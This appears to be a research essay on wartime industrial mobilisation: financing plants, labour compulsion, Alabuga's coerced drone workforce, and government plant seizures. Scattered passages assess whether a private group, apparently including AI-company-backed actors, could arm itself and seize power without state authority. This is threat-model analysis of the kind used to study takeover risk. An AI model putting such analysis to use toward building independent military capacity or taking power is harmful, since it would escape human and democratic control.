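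Some contracts in the First World War had instead paid a percentage of the cost, which rewarded the contractor for spending more. At 5 percent, the fee in this example would have risen from $1 million to $1.5 million. Congress outlawed this type of contract, according to *Acquisition in World War II*. A fixed fee removed that reward but gave the contractor little reason to save money.

From 1941 the Army and Navy could also pay up to half of the contract price in advance, and contractors could pass two fifths of the advance to subcontractors. In 1942 the government added V loans, bank loans guaranteed by the military, which covered most of the bank's loss if a contractor defaulted. Banks made 8,771 of these loans, worth about $10.3 billion. Losses were about 0.06 percent of the amount lent, and the fees the military received more than covered them. War industries' share of all bank lending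 rose from 6 percent in 1941 to 18 percent in 1943.

A guarantee was also very cheap for machine tools, the lathes, drills and grinders that factories need before they can make anything else. Many manufacturers were small firms that could not afford to build tools without a buyer. From December 1940, the Defense Plant Corporation ordered tools in advance and paid 30 percent of the price immediately. If a manufacturer found another customer, it returned the advance. Otherwise the Corporation took the tool and paid the remaining 70 percent.

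The Corporation placed about $1.9 billion of these orders, which covered nearly half of the machine tools made in the United States between 1941 and 1945. Its final net investment in unsold tools was under $3 million, because the war continued and customers bought the rest. If peace had come in 1941, the Corporation might have been left with warehouses full of lathes, a risk the toolmakers could not afford to take themselves.

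### How much the government paid for

According to White, the government directly financed about two thirds of the roughly $25 billion spent on industrial facilities in the Second World War, compared with about a tenth of $6 billion in 1917 to 1919. White warns that this contrast is somewhat misleading. In the First World War, the War Department often paid for factories through the price of the goods and let contractors keep them, so the government's real share was higher than a tenth.

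*Was the Arsenal of Democracy an Engine of Mobility?* (Garin and Rothbaum 2020) uses a lower total for the Second World War but separates new plants from work on existing ones. The last row and the percentages in the table are derived from the paper's figures.

| Investment | Total, billion dollars | Paid by government, billion dollars | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plant capital | 20.3 | 15.9 | 78 percent |
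| New plants | 13.9 | 12.3 | 88 percent |
| Expansions and conversions | 6.4 | 3.6 | 56 percent |

Private firms paid for almost half of the work on their existing factories, but only about an eighth of the new ones. An extension to an existing plant was more likely to be useful in peacetime, and its owner already had the managers and workers to run it.

### Did novelty require public money?

Bossie and Mason's general explanation for this pattern is that the faster an economy has to change, and the less the new production resembles the old, the more risk the state has to carry. Prices work well enough when firms make small adjustments and can expect conditions to stay much the same. In a rapid transformation, firms do not know what demand will be, several industries have to expand before any of them has secure customers, and some of the necessary technology may not exist yet.

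They support the rule by comparing three industries. Steel was an established industry whose technology changed little, and private firms made most of the investment. Aircraft makers had to produce far more than before, with new designs and methods, and the government usually owned the new plants. It provided 89 percent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945. Synthetic rubber had hardly existed as an American industry, and the government paid for essentially all of it. The Defense Plant Corporation spent about $700 million on 51 plants, and production grew more than thirtyfold between 1941 and 1945.

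The comparison is persuasive about shares but less so about amounts. Henderson lists $1.26 billion in authorisations for steel and pig iron, more than the $1.06 billion for synthetic rubber. Even an established industry with familiar technology received a lot of public money when it had to expand quickly.

Private firms also had reasons besides novelty to stay away. The government was the only likely customer for most bombers, and it wanted many plants far from the coasts and from existing industrial cities, where enemy attack or congestion might disrupt them, while firms preferred to expand near their existing operations. Garin and Rothbaum found that 18 large public plants sold by 1947 fetched an average of about 40 percent of their construction cost. This suggests that private owners would have been right to expect a loss, though some of it would have come from the locations and sizes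 the military chose. Bossie and Mason, who were arguing for public investment in climate and pandemic policy, do not separate the effect of novelty from these other influences.

Their rule shows that somebody must be willing to lose a large amount of money on a factory, but not that it has to be a state. In 1940, only the government was willing and able to take that risk on the necessary scale.

### Compulsion or a rich buyer?

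British and French orders provide the best test, because both governments bought American aircraft without any authority over American firms. By February 1941 they had committed $123 million to expanding aircraft plants and speeding up production. Their orders had roughly quadrupled American capacity to make aircraft engines, mostly before the large American programme began in June 1940. Their money had also added about 6.3 million square feet of floor space at the main manufacturers, equal to almost two fifths of the industry's growth between January 1939 and January 1941. *Expansion of Aircraft Production* credits the two governments' orders and investment with bringing the peak of American production forward by as much as a year.

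Money alone therefore started a considerable expansion. Some manufacturers had so many profitable British orders in late 1940 that they were not eager for American government contracts. But the added floor space was less than 4 percent of what the industry occupied at the end of 1943, and Britain could not pay for much more. It could tax its citizens and issue pounds, but it needed dollars. By the end of 1940 it had almost run out of them, and American law prevented it from borrowing more. The orders continued to grow only because Congress agreed in March 1941 to supply allies at American expense.

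Compulsion mattered most in raising the money. Federal spending rose from 8–10 percent of national output in the 1930s to around 40 percent between 1942 and 1945. No company could tax the population or rely on a central bank to create money for such a programme. Factories were the smaller part of the cost. By March 1942 the government had appropriated or authorised $137 billion for defence and war, more than five times what the country spent on industrial facilities during the whole war.

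Spending the money required much less compulsion. A private buyer could also offer leases, advance payments, purchase guarantees and cost-plus contracts. Only the state could grant tax write-offs, but a private buyer could offer a subsidy instead. The bargaining was not entirely free, because the Selective Training and Service Act of September 1940 already let the War and Navy Departments place orders that firms had to accept. Even so, a large firm could hold out for better terms. American Affairs recounts that Bethlehem Steel secured a much friendlier deal in 1941 than other steelmakers did.

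A private buyer would have to be rich and patient. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation achieved little in defence while it lent on normal commercial terms, and became effective when it accepted that a factory might be worthless after the war. A group that wanted weapons to take power might also accept such a loss, since it would not expect to earn the money back by selling them. Its investors might be less willing to accept it, although leading AI companies can raise a great deal of capital.

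Suppliers would also have to trust the buyer's promises. A toolmaker could assume that the American government would still exist in two years and would pay for the tools it had ordered. A company's guarantee is worth less if the company might fail, and very little if the supplier suspects the company of planning an uprising. The group could avoid part of this problem by building and running its own factories. It would then carry the risk itself and not have to persuade a contractor like Wright, but it would still need tools, materials and components from others.

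### Equity stakes and munitions plants since 2025

The American government has returned to direct investment in industry. In February 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Over the following year his administration acquired stakes in the rare earths producer MP Materials, the chipmaker Intel and the metals smelter Korea Zinc, as American Affairs reported in spring 2026.

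When the government buys shares, it takes on part of the gains and losses of the whole company, whereas under a wartime lease the Defense Plant Corporation owned a particular factory and had no stake in the operator's other business. Buying shares can supply capital, but it does not by itself guarantee that anyone will buy what the company makes. It is therefore a weaker remedy for the problem of 1940, when manufacturers worried less about finding cash than about losing their only customer.

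Munitions makers still have this problem. The Pentagon continues to use government-owned, contractor-operated plants, but American Affairs argues that decades of inconsistent orders and low investment have left some of them in very poor condition. Shell production has nevertheless grown quickly during the war in Ukraine, according to Denain and Rivière's figures. American Affairs recommends multi-year contracts with substantially more funding. If a $100 million production line has guaranteed orders for only one year, its owner must recover the full cost that year or gamble on later sales. With five years of guaranteed orders, the owner needs to recover only $20 million a year, apart from interest.

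## Directed, conscripted and forced labour

The new war factories needed millions of workers, and at first American employers could easily hire them. Gropman puts unemployment at still five million at the end of 1941. Within two years the armed forces and the factories had absorbed most of these people, and employers were short of labour. The other large belligerents also ran short, most of them earlier. Governments used very different amounts of force to get workers. The United States relied mainly on wages, backed by the military draft, while Germany enslaved millions of foreigners.

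### The United States: wages and the draft

No American law allowed the government to order a civilian into a factory. Workers went because the jobs paid well. Gropman cites an estimate by Alan Milward that wages rose by 50 percent before tax while prices rose by 20 percent, so the average worker's pay bought about a quarter more. Women made up a third of the aircraft workforce in 1943, and by July 1944 held 36.9 percent of the jobs in industries with prime contracts.

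Men of military age had less freedom to change jobs because of the draft. Local draft boards could defer a man whose work they considered essential. A 25-year-old machinist could leave an aircraft plant for a furniture factory, but he might lose his deferment and end up in the infantry. In December 1944 the administration made this threat explicit by telling the boards to call up men under 38 who left essential jobs without permission.

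The War Manpower Commission, which Roosevelt created in April 1942, controlled hiring. In many areas, a worker who wanted to leave an essential job needed a certificate before another employer could hire him. The Commission also set employment ceilings, which limited how many people a less urgent plant could employ. These rules restricted employers more than workers, who could still quit and stay at home. Many workers moved between war jobs, and the War Production Board considered some of this turnover useful because it brought people to plants that urgently needed them.

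The government also limited how much employers could pay. From 1942 the National War Labor Board had to approve most pay rises, and it generally refused to let an industry's basic rates go more than 15 percent above their level of January 1941. Without such a limit, two shipyards short of welders could have kept outbidding each other without increasing the total number of welders. But the limit made recruitment harder for industries that had always paid badly. In 1944 foundries, textile mills, mines and lumber camps struggled to find staff, partly because of their low wages. The Army released soldiers on furlough to work in some of these industries, and the Manpower Commission brought in workers from the West Indies.

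Despite these difficulties and the loss of a million munitions workers over the year, industry completed most of the war programmes of 1944 on time. Longer hours made up some of the loss. Employment in the steel industry fell by 10 percent, but the remaining workers worked longer weeks, so total hours fell by less than 2 percent and output rose by almost a million tons. But plants that tried a 10-hour day had more accidents, illness and absence, and the War Production Board concluded that 48 hours a week was best for most industrial work.

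Payment by results may have helped even more. In 1944, about a million workers joined new incentive plans that tied their wages to output. According to reports on these plans, output per hour rose by about 40 percent in the first 90 days, while wages rose by 15 to 20 percent. The gain in output may be exaggerated, because an incentive plan was one of the few legal ways to raise pay, so employers and unions had a motive to report good results. The plants with the most room for improvement may also have been the first to adopt these plans.

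Free workers could also strike. The United States lost 13.5 million working days to strikes in 1943, about three times as many as in 1942. That was about a quarter of a day per person in a civilian labour force of around 55 million, but a coalfield strike could do much more damage than the number of days lost would indicate.

Roosevelt asked Congress for a national service law in January 1944, partly to prevent strikes. The heads of the War and Navy Departments supported him, but unions and employers' associations opposed the law, and Congress did not act. He asked again a year later, after the German offensive in Belgium. In February 1945 the House passed a bill covering men between 18 and 45, but the Senate rejected a compromise version in April, about a month before Germany surrendered.

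The events of late 1944 are the best argument for a national service law. Victory in Europe seemed close, the military cut some of its orders, and workers left. When the fighting proved harder than expected and orders rose again, plants could not quickly get them back. Such a law might have kept them from leaving. But the War Production Board thought the country had enough workers in total and described the problem as many local shortages in particular skills and plants. Conscription could have moved a textile worker to a foundry, but she would still have needed training.

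### Britain: direction and the call-up of women

Britain had about a third of America's population and had been at war since 1939. In May 1940 Parliament let the Minister of Labour, the trade union leader Ernest Bevin, direct anyone in the country to do any work he chose. Bevin preferred persuasion and used this power cautiously at first.

The Essential Work Order of March 1941 applied to plants on an official list. Workers in these plants needed an official's permission to leave, and employers needed it to dismiss them, except for serious misconduct. Workers also received a guaranteed weekly wage, and the ministry would list a plant only if it met certain standards of pay and welfare.

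From the spring of 1941, women had to register for employment, one age group at a time. Officials interviewed those who seemed available and pressed them to take war work. In December Parliament made unmarried women between 20 and 30 liable to conscription. They could choose between the women's military services, civil defence and certain jobs in industry.

Gropman reports that women who had not previously worked outside the home accounted for 80 percent of the growth in the British labour force between 1939 and 1943. In Britain, 30 percent of women aged 14 and over stayed at home, compared with about 60 percent in the United States. Compulsion probably explains part of this difference, but Britain also fought for longer, and many women volunteered before officials could direct them. British munitions output rose by about 70 percent between 1941 and 1943 and then stopped growing, by which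 time few people were left to call up.

Many coal miners had joined the army or moved to better-paid factory work before officials restricted them from leaving the pits. From December 1943 the ministry drew lots among young men due for military service and sent about one in ten underground. These conscripts and the men who chose the mines over the armed forces, together known as "Bevin Boys", numbered around 48,000. National coal output still fell in 1944 and again in 1945. It might have fallen further without them, but new and often unwilling recruits could not replace experienced miners at the coalface.

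### Germany's Auxiliary Service Law of 1916

Germany had tried a general labour law in the First World War. In August 1916 the army's new leaders, Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff, launched the Hindenburg Programme, which aimed to double the output of ammunition and triple that of artillery and machine guns by the following spring. To find the workers, the government introduced the Auxiliary Service Law in December. It made every man between 17 and 60 who was not in the armed forces liable for war work.

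The government needed parliament's support, and allies of the trade unions there changed the bill. Under the final version, a worker could leave his job if another offered substantially better pay, and joint boards of employers and workers settled disputes. War plants were competing for the same skilled men, who could now use the law to move between them. Employers complained that the law increased turnover and wages.

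The law also brought in few new workers, because most fit men were already in the army or at work and it did not apply to women. Industry got many of its skilled workers from the army, which released hundreds of thousands of soldiers. The programme overloaded the railways, and factories ran short of coal during the winter. Output of several weapons still rose considerably in 1917, though often later than planned, and the law probably contributed little to the increase.

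The army also deported about 60,000 Belgians to Germany. Many found no work there, several foreign governments protested, and the deportations ended after a few months. Bevin later had similar formal powers, but he could draw on millions of women who had no paid job, and the unions largely cooperated with him.

### The Soviet Union: workers bound to their plants

Soviet workers lost the right to quit a year before the German invasion. Under a decree of June 1940, anyone who left a job without permission faced two to four months in prison. A worker who arrived more than 20 minutes late could lose up to a quarter of his pay for six months. In December 1941 the state began treating people who left war plants as deserters and sentencing them to five to eight years. From February 1942 it could also send townspeople without jobs into industry and construction. It also drafted large numbers of teenagers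 into factory training schools.

The state also used the labour of some 4.5 million prisoners, according to Gropman. Hundreds of thousands of labour camp inmates died in 1942 and 1943, mostly from hunger and disease.

Despite these penalties, many workers escaped from war plants because of hunger and terrible housing. Managers and village officials often made little effort to find the workers, and courts convicted many of them in their absence.

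According to figures by the economic historian Mark Harrison, which Gropman reprints, Soviet national product fell by about 44 percent between 1940 and 1942, as the German army occupied much of the country, yet munitions output more than doubled. Women's share of the labour force rose from 38 to 53 percent in the same period.

It is difficult to tell how much the decrees contributed, because food rations may have kept more people at work than the threat of prison did. When shops are almost empty, a higher wage attracts few people, so an employer has to offer food. The Soviet state controlled most of the food supply, and a factory job came with a ration. A private employer could in principle offer food too, but only if it could get supplies during a famine.

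### Germany: forced labour on a vast scale

In the Second World War, Germany sent so many men to the front that it could not staff its arms industry without outside labour. Some foreigners came voluntarily, especially early in the war. From March 1942 Fritz Sauckel, whom Hitler had put in charge of labour, set quotas for the occupied countries, and German forces and local police used threats and round-ups to fill them. Most of the victims came from Poland and the Soviet Union. The number of foreign workers and prisoners of war in Germany rose from about 3 million in 1941 to more than 7 million in 1944, roughly a quarter of the workforce. The SS also hired out concentration camp prisoners to arms manufacturers.

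German munitions output almost tripled over the same three years. Forced labour made much of this possible, but the increase also came from simpler designs, longer production runs and a larger supply of metal.

Estimates of forced workers' output varied widely. Employers often rated skilled western Europeans nearly as productive as Germans, and starving Soviet prisoners and camp inmates half as productive or less. Some firms asked for better rations because better-fed workers produced more.

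Gropman reproduces a comparison of output per hour in which the United States equals 100. German manufacturing stood at 41 before the war, and German munitions plants stood at 48 in 1944, above Britain at 41 and the Soviet Union at 39. An industry with many forced workers could evidently still produce weapons at a reasonable rate, but these figures are not evidence that forced labour made German industry more productive. The earlier German figure covers all manufacturing and the later one only munitions, and both depend on machinery as well as workers.

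Historians estimate that about 13 million foreigners worked in Germany during the war and that some 2.5 million of them died. More than 3 million Soviet prisoners of war died in German captivity, some of whom are also counted in the 2.5 million. About 2 million of the prisoners had died by early 1942, mostly from hunger, disease and shootings, before Germany had put many of them to work. The regime also murdered millions of Jews, including many who could have worked, and these crimes worsened the labour shortage in its factories.

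### Russia's Alabuga drone plant

Russia has staffed its largest drone factory with a mixture of paid, deceived and forced workers. The factory is in the Alabuga special economic zone, near the town of Yelabuga in Tatarstan, and makes the Geran, a long-range attack drone based on the Iranian Shahed. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Human Rights Abuses in Drone Production at Yelabuga*, divide the workforce into three groups:

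- Russian students, some as young as 15, enter through a technical college in the zone. They work shifts of up to 12 hours as "work experience", with pay tied to strict quotas, and managers threaten them with fines if they tell their families what they are making. There are thousands of students, and about a third work on drones.
- Women between 16 and 22, mainly from Africa and other poor regions, come through a programme called Alabuga Start. Recruiters promise jobs in hospitality, and the employer deducts the cost of flights, housing and language classes.
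- North Koreans work there under an arrangement between the two governments. Their own government takes most of their pay and decides whether they may leave.

The Insider's *Up to 12,000 North Koreans work under conditions of forced labor* (2026), another account of the same research, adds that the foreign women lose their passports on arrival and that about 90 percent of them end up assembling drones. Recruiters had offered them service jobs paying from $500 a month.

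The number of North Koreans is uncertain. Ukrainian intelligence estimates that as many as 12,000 have gone to Alabuga. Meduza's *Up to 25,000 North Koreans may be making military drones in Russia* (2026) takes its figure, which covers the whole Russian drone industry, from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of 11 countries that tracks breaches of United Nations sanctions. But MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) puts all North Korean workers in Russia at 15,000 to 30,000 at the end of 2025. The 25,000 figure is best read as an upper limit, because it would leave few workers for construction and other jobs unless many more had arrived since.

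The monitors report that Russia admits these workers on student visas to disguise the breach of sanctions. North Koreans in Russia earn an average of about $7,500 a year, of which their government confiscates 80 to 90 percent, leaving them $750 to $1,500. The Insider reports pay of about $2.50 an hour at Alabuga. At that rate, a worker would need 3,000 hours to earn $7,500, or almost 58 hours a week for all 52 weeks of the year.

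North Korea rejects the findings and calls the monitoring team a "ghost group" backed by the United States (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*). A Russian court case provides better evidence that North Koreans work at the plant. The court convicted a North Korean of stealing and using a credit card, and the case revealed that he worked at the drone factory (Sokolin, 2026, *Petty theft case exposes North Korean worker at key Russian drone facility*). One conviction does not establish how many other North Koreans work there. Satellite images analysed by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) show finished housing at the site for about 20,000 workers. That is enough for 12,000 North Koreans, but the plant would need more housing or local workers to reach the 40,000 employees that Ukrainian intelligence eventually expects.

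Cha and Kim put the plant's capacity at more than 5,500 drones a month. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* reports the most recent output estimate, made by Ukrainian military intelligence in October 2026. It puts production across all of Russia at about 10,000 drones a month, mostly at Alabuga. Roughly 4,000 of these are jet-powered, 2,000 are the older Geran-2, and much of the rest are unarmed decoys. The total is plausible, since Russia launched more than 8,000 drones at Ukraine in May 2026. It is also close to Russia's reported target for the year of 60,000 long-range drones and 50,000 decoys, or about 9,200 a month, but both figures come from Ukrainian intelligence, so neither independently confirms the other.

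We cannot isolate the effect of coerced labour from these numbers, because Russia also greatly expanded automated assembly lines and workshops for carbon-fibre airframes at Alabuga, and its government guaranteed the orders. Coercion gave the plant cheap workers who found it hard to leave, while the army was competing for Russian men. A richer employer might have attracted enough people with higher wages.

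Much of the coercion at Alabuga also works without a general labour law. An unscrupulous private company could lie to recruits, take their passports and put them in debt. This is illegal almost everywhere, so the company would need the authorities to tolerate it, and a plant with thousands of such workers would be hard to hide. The arrangement with North Korea, however, depends on two governments.

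### Where compulsion was necessary

Harrison's figures allow a rough comparison of the four main producers of the Second World War. Munitions output is in billions of dollars at 1944 American prices, and the growth factors are calculated from it. The last column gives the largest share of national income that each country devoted to the war in any year with data.

| Country | Strongest general form of labour control | Output in 1941 | Output in 1944 | Growth factor | Peak war share of income |
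|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Draft deferments, limits on hiring | 4.5 | 42 | 9.3 | 47 percent |
| Britain | Direction and conscription | 6.5 | 11 | 1.7 | 57 percent |
| Soviet Union | Prison for leaving a job | 8.5 | 16 | 1.9 | 76 percent |
| Germany | Mass forced labour | 6 | 17 | 2.8 | 76 percent |

The United States had the mildest controls, yet it grew fastest and produced almost as much as the other three countries together, so a production surge did not require industrial conscription. Its faster growth cannot be credited to free labour, because it began mobilising later, from a low level, and had advantages unrelated to labour law: unemployed workers, many women without paid jobs, abundant raw materials and factories that no enemy could bomb. Americans could even consume more during the war, so wages were worth earning.

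The other three countries had much less room. The Soviet Union and Germany each put about three quarters of national income into the war at their peak, which left little for workers to buy with higher wages. Some compulsion was probably necessary for the three countries to produce so many weapons and keep such large armies in the field. The case for compulsion is strongest for the Soviet Union, which had lost much of its territory and food supply. It is weaker for Britain, which recruited many of the people it needed through volunteering and wages. Germany could have fielded a smaller army, recruited more German women or treated foreign workers well enough to attract volunteers, although any of these would have conflicted with the regime's aims.

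State power still helped the United States staff its war plants. Deferments kept skilled men in their jobs, the fear of losing a deferment discouraged quitting, and wage controls stopped employers from bidding up wages for the same workers. But the draft had also caused much of the labour shortage, so deferments were partly protecting industry from the government's own demand for soldiers. In 1944 the armed forces averaged 11.38 million people, most of whom could otherwise have worked.

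A company that armed itself in peacetime would not have to raise an army of millions and could recruit from the whole labour market. If it needed 20,000 assembly workers, it could outbid other employers for them, and it would need fewer if robots did part of the work. If the incumbent state mobilised against it, however, the government could draft the company's employees or forbid them to work there, and the company could not grant them deferments.

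## Closing, converting and seizing plants

A company that outbid other employers for workers would still need factories. Wartime governments could use existing ones. They stopped civilian production, seized plants, and pressed firms to share designs with competitors. American officials relied far more on stopping civilian production than on seizing plants, though histories often group all these powers together as the "conversion" of industry.

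### The end of civilian cars

The American car industry estimated that in 1939 it used 18 percent of the country's steel, half of its rubber and almost a tenth of its aluminium. It also had many engineers and managers who understood mass production, whereas aircraft makers still built planes largely by hand. Yet it made few weapons before 1942. According to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, the industry's military output was worth 4.7 percent of the value of its cars and trucks in 1940 and 25 percent in 1941. Military vehicles and their parts, which needed little conversion, made up more than half of that military output in both years.

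Carmakers resisted converting their plants to aircraft production because car sales were the best since 1929 and aircraft looked harder to make and less profitable. A company that switched to bombers would also lose customers to its rivals and might not get them back after the war. By early 1941, officials had concluded that no carmaker would convert its existing factories unless all its competitors did the same, so the government paid for new factories.

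Aircraft makers were also reluctant, because they did not want the car industry as a competitor. William Knudsen, the former head of General Motors who was directing war production, hesitated to cut civilian output before there were enough military orders to keep the workers employed.

In December 1940 the union leader Walter Reuther proposed using idle capacity in car plants to build 500 fighters a day. The companies replied that only 10 to 15 percent of their machine tools could make munitions. They had greatly underestimated, since about 66 percent of the tools were doing war work by June 1942. But Reuther's plan also had faults, because the military had a greater shortage of bombers than of fighters, and mass production would have required it to freeze designs that were soon out of date.

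On 3 May 1941 the Office of Production Management ordered the first compulsory cut in car production, a reduction of 20 percent in the model year that began in August. Because it measured the cut against output in the previous 12 months, carmakers spent the summer stockpiling steel and building as many cars as they could. A firm that raised its output by a quarter in those 12 months could obey the order and still make as many cars as before. In August the government and the industry agreed on a reduction of 43.4 percent, mainly to save scarce materials.

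After Pearl Harbor, officials banned the sale of new cars from the beginning of January 1942, as the Evening Post's *Turning Over to War* (1942) reported. On 20 January Donald Nelson, the head of the new War Production Board, ordered manufacturers to stop making cars and light trucks at the end of the month. The order applied regardless of existing contracts, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *War Industries* (1942). Dealers still had about 450,000 new cars, which the government rationed. Carmakers resumed civilian production in 1945.

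The ban closed every carmaker's civilian market at the same time, so none would lose sales to a rival by converting to military work. Military contracts followed quickly, and by June 1942 the industry held $15 billion of them.

The Board issued many other limitation orders. *War Production Board*, a history of its railway orders, records that one of April 1942 required locomotive builders to get permission before starting work. Four days later, officials and the industry met and decided which firm would build which type. Related orders restricted the use of a material across many products. The Office for Emergency Management's *Victory* (1942), a government bulletin, announced a ban on cobalt in pigments, thinner tin coatings on cans, and a rule that manufacturers pack twice as many pairs of stockings in each box. Officials expected the stocking rule to save 7 million pounds of boxboard a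 year.

Unlike a priority rating, a limitation order also bound a manufacturer that already had a warehouse full of metal.

### How long conversion took

In January 1942 General Motors agreed to build the Wildcat, a Navy fighter designed by Grumman, at its car plant in Linden, New Jersey. Workers spent more than two months stripping out old equipment and rearranging the plant, according to General Aviation News (2020). The first plane, essentially a hand-built prototype, flew on 31 August. Linden had delivered only 23 fighters by the end of the year, although this was ahead of schedule, and large-scale production came in 1943. The plant had trouble buying parts because the usual suppliers were busy with orders from other aircraft makers.

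Cadillac was faster. It delivered its first M5 light tank 55 days after it stopped making cars, and the second 17 days later, according to the New Cadillac Database. But Cadillac had received the order in November 1941, about three months before car production stopped, and the tank had much more in common with a car than a fighter did, since it used Cadillac's car engines and transmissions.

Clearing a factory could be very quick. A February 1942 photograph, the Detroit Public Library's *Presses and tools in parking lot, Chevrolet plant, Flint, Michigan* (1942), shows equipment worth millions of dollars outdoors because Chevrolet had no time to find storage. Making the new machinery took much longer. The table gives the averages from *Expansion of Aircraft Production*.

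| Project | Average time to reach full production |
|---|---|
| Enlarging an aircraft plant already in operation | 21 months |
| Building a new aircraft engine plant | 23 months |
| Converting a car engine plant to aircraft engines | about 23 months |
| Switching an aircraft plant to another type of plane | 28 months |
| Building a new aircraft assembly plant | 31 months |

Converting an engine plant was no faster than building a new one, because making the special machinery took as long as putting up the factory. A plant that took 28 months to switch to another type of plane lost less than 28 months of production, because it could keep making the old type for much of that time.

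Most car factories also lacked the floor space and headroom to assemble large aircraft. Carmakers contributed mainly engines and parts, often from new government-financed plants. They built well over half of the country's aircraft engines between July 1940 and August 1945. The metal, engineers and workers that the ban freed were therefore probably at least as valuable as the old car factories.

### Why the government seized plants

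Few of the American government's plant seizures during the Second World War happened because an owner refused to make weapons. Justice Felix Frankfurter attached a list of earlier seizures to his opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's 1952 case on the seizure of steel mills. The list has 59 entries for the war up to Japan's surrender, and 51 of them (86 percent) arose from labour disputes. Some entries cover a whole industry, such as the railways or the coal mines, so the number of workplaces seized was much larger than the number of entries.

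Poor management, high costs or late deliveries led to five of the other eight seizures. The government also took over an explosives company suspected of bribing procurement officers, and an unfinished Oklahoma power project whose state-run owner had defaulted on a federal loan. Only one firm on the list, Lord Manufacturing of Pennsylvania, lost its plant for refusing to deliver goods at the price the Navy set.

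The threat of seizure may have mattered more than these numbers indicate. Under the Selective Training and Service Act, the president could take over a plant if its owner refused a compulsory order, so most owners had good reason to accept. They also expected to make money. Gropman quotes Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, as saying that a capitalist country preparing for war has to let business profit from it. A list of seizures doesn't show how many owners complied out of fear and how many for profit.

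In the First World War, the Army sometimes took buildings simply because it needed the space. It requisitioned a carpet company's plant in Massachusetts for one cartridge maker, and three properties in New Jersey, including a tea company's, for another. In September 1918 it also seized two factories that had failed to fill compulsory orders.

Most seizures of the Second World War were meant to end or prevent a strike. Workers at North American Aviation in California walked out on 5 June 1941. The government took over the plant on 9 June, and the strike ended the next day. *Government Seizures in Labor Disputes* (Willcox and Landis, 1948) describes the usual procedure as little more than a formality. A few officers arrived, put up a flag and some notices, and often appointed the company's president as the government's manager. Strikers normally went back to work, partly out of patriotism.

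The procedure was less gentle when the company had caused the dispute. Roosevelt ordered the seizure of Montgomery Ward's Chicago facilities in April 1944 after the mail-order and retail firm refused to obey a National War Labor Board ruling in favour of a union. The chairman, Sewell Avery, would not leave his office, so two soldiers carried him out, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*.

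The government returned the property on 9 May, but in December it seized the company's facilities in Detroit and elsewhere and kept them until October 1945. A federal judge ruled that the seizure law covered production but not retail distribution. An appeals court disagreed. Lawfare describes the Montgomery Ward seizures as the most controversial of the war. They did little to increase weapons production directly, since the company mostly sold consumer goods, but they showed other employers that the government would enforce the Board's decisions.

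### Taking over failing manufacturers

Brewster Aeronautical, which made Navy aircraft, is a better example of a seizure meant to increase production. The government took it over in April 1942 because of inefficient management and late deliveries, installed new directors, and returned the company after about a month. The majority shareholders placed their votes in a trust that supported the new president for two and a half years. Brewster still performed badly, and the Navy ended its aircraft contract in 1944.

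Britain went further with Short Brothers, which built the Stirling heavy bomber. Stafford Cripps, the Minister of Aircraft Production, was dissatisfied with the company's management. In March 1943 he used emergency regulations to transfer all its shares to the state, which allowed the government to replace the management permanently. The company remained mostly in public ownership until 1989.

The shareholders received the market value of their individual shares. They argued that the state had acquired control of a whole company, which was worth more than the sum of the separate holdings. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected this argument in 1948. A private bidder usually has to pay a considerable premium for control, and some shareholders may still refuse to sell.

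Seizing a factory did not automatically improve how it was run, so seizure was most useful when the government could find somebody more competent to take charge. When the Navy took over a shipyard in Los Angeles, it brought in another shipbuilding company to operate it. In September 1943 American officers were so unhappy with Ford's Willow Run bomber plant that they suggested the government take over its management. The War Department rejected the idea and pressured Ford instead. The plant reached its peak of 428 bombers a month in August 1944.

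### Compensation and the limits of presidential power

American law required the government to pay for what it took. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, for example, the president set a price for requisitioned property. An owner who thought the price too low could take 75 percent of it immediately and sue for the remaining 25 percent plus anything above the president's figure.

Even a largely formal seizure could make the government liable. During a wartime seizure of the coal mines, the Pewee Coal Company had to pay higher wages under a War Labor Board decision. In 1951 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $2,241.46 for the resulting loss.

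A president also needs legal authority to seize property. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills a few hours before a national strike was due to begin. The companies' presidents were to stay on as managers. Truman relied on the general powers of his office rather than a particular law, and the companies sued. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had acted unlawfully.

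Two laws allowed the president to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. It called the procedure in one of the laws too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes. The ruling left Congress free to authorise seizures, but it denied the president a general power to take over industry whenever production was at risk. A small group allied with a president would therefore not automatically gain this power unless Congress had granted it or officials were willing to ignore the courts.

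### Weapons built by rivals

A government that needs more of a successful weapon may want other firms to build it. The designer may object, because those firms could become permanent competitors. Early in 1940 Hamilton Standard told the Army it wanted to keep its monopoly on hydraulic propellers and would not license other producers. Two companies made practically all the shock absorbers for American landing gear and held the patents. Such firms often accepted new suppliers only after officials pressed them hard.

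Under an American law of 1910, which Congress extended in 1918, a patent owner could not stop a government contractor from using the invention and could only sue the government for reasonable compensation. This works much like a compulsory licence, except that no official has to negotiate one beforehand.

In practice the government mostly arranged licences by agreement. In 1941 officials organised a group of companies to build Boeing's B-17 bomber. Two of Boeing's competitors, Douglas and Vega (part of Lockheed), agreed to make it under licence and built 5,750 of the 12,731 B-17s, or 45 percent. Boeing had little to gain by refusing, because its own factories were full and heavy bombers had almost no buyers besides the government.

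Large customers could not always get what they wanted. In 1940 Knudsen tried to persuade Henry Ford to manufacture a Rolls-Royce aircraft engine, but Ford refused to produce any for Britain, so Knudsen gave the work to Packard. Wright Aeronautical preferred to expand its own plants and was slower to license its engines than its main rival, Pratt & Whitney, though Studebaker and Dodge eventually built Wright engines.

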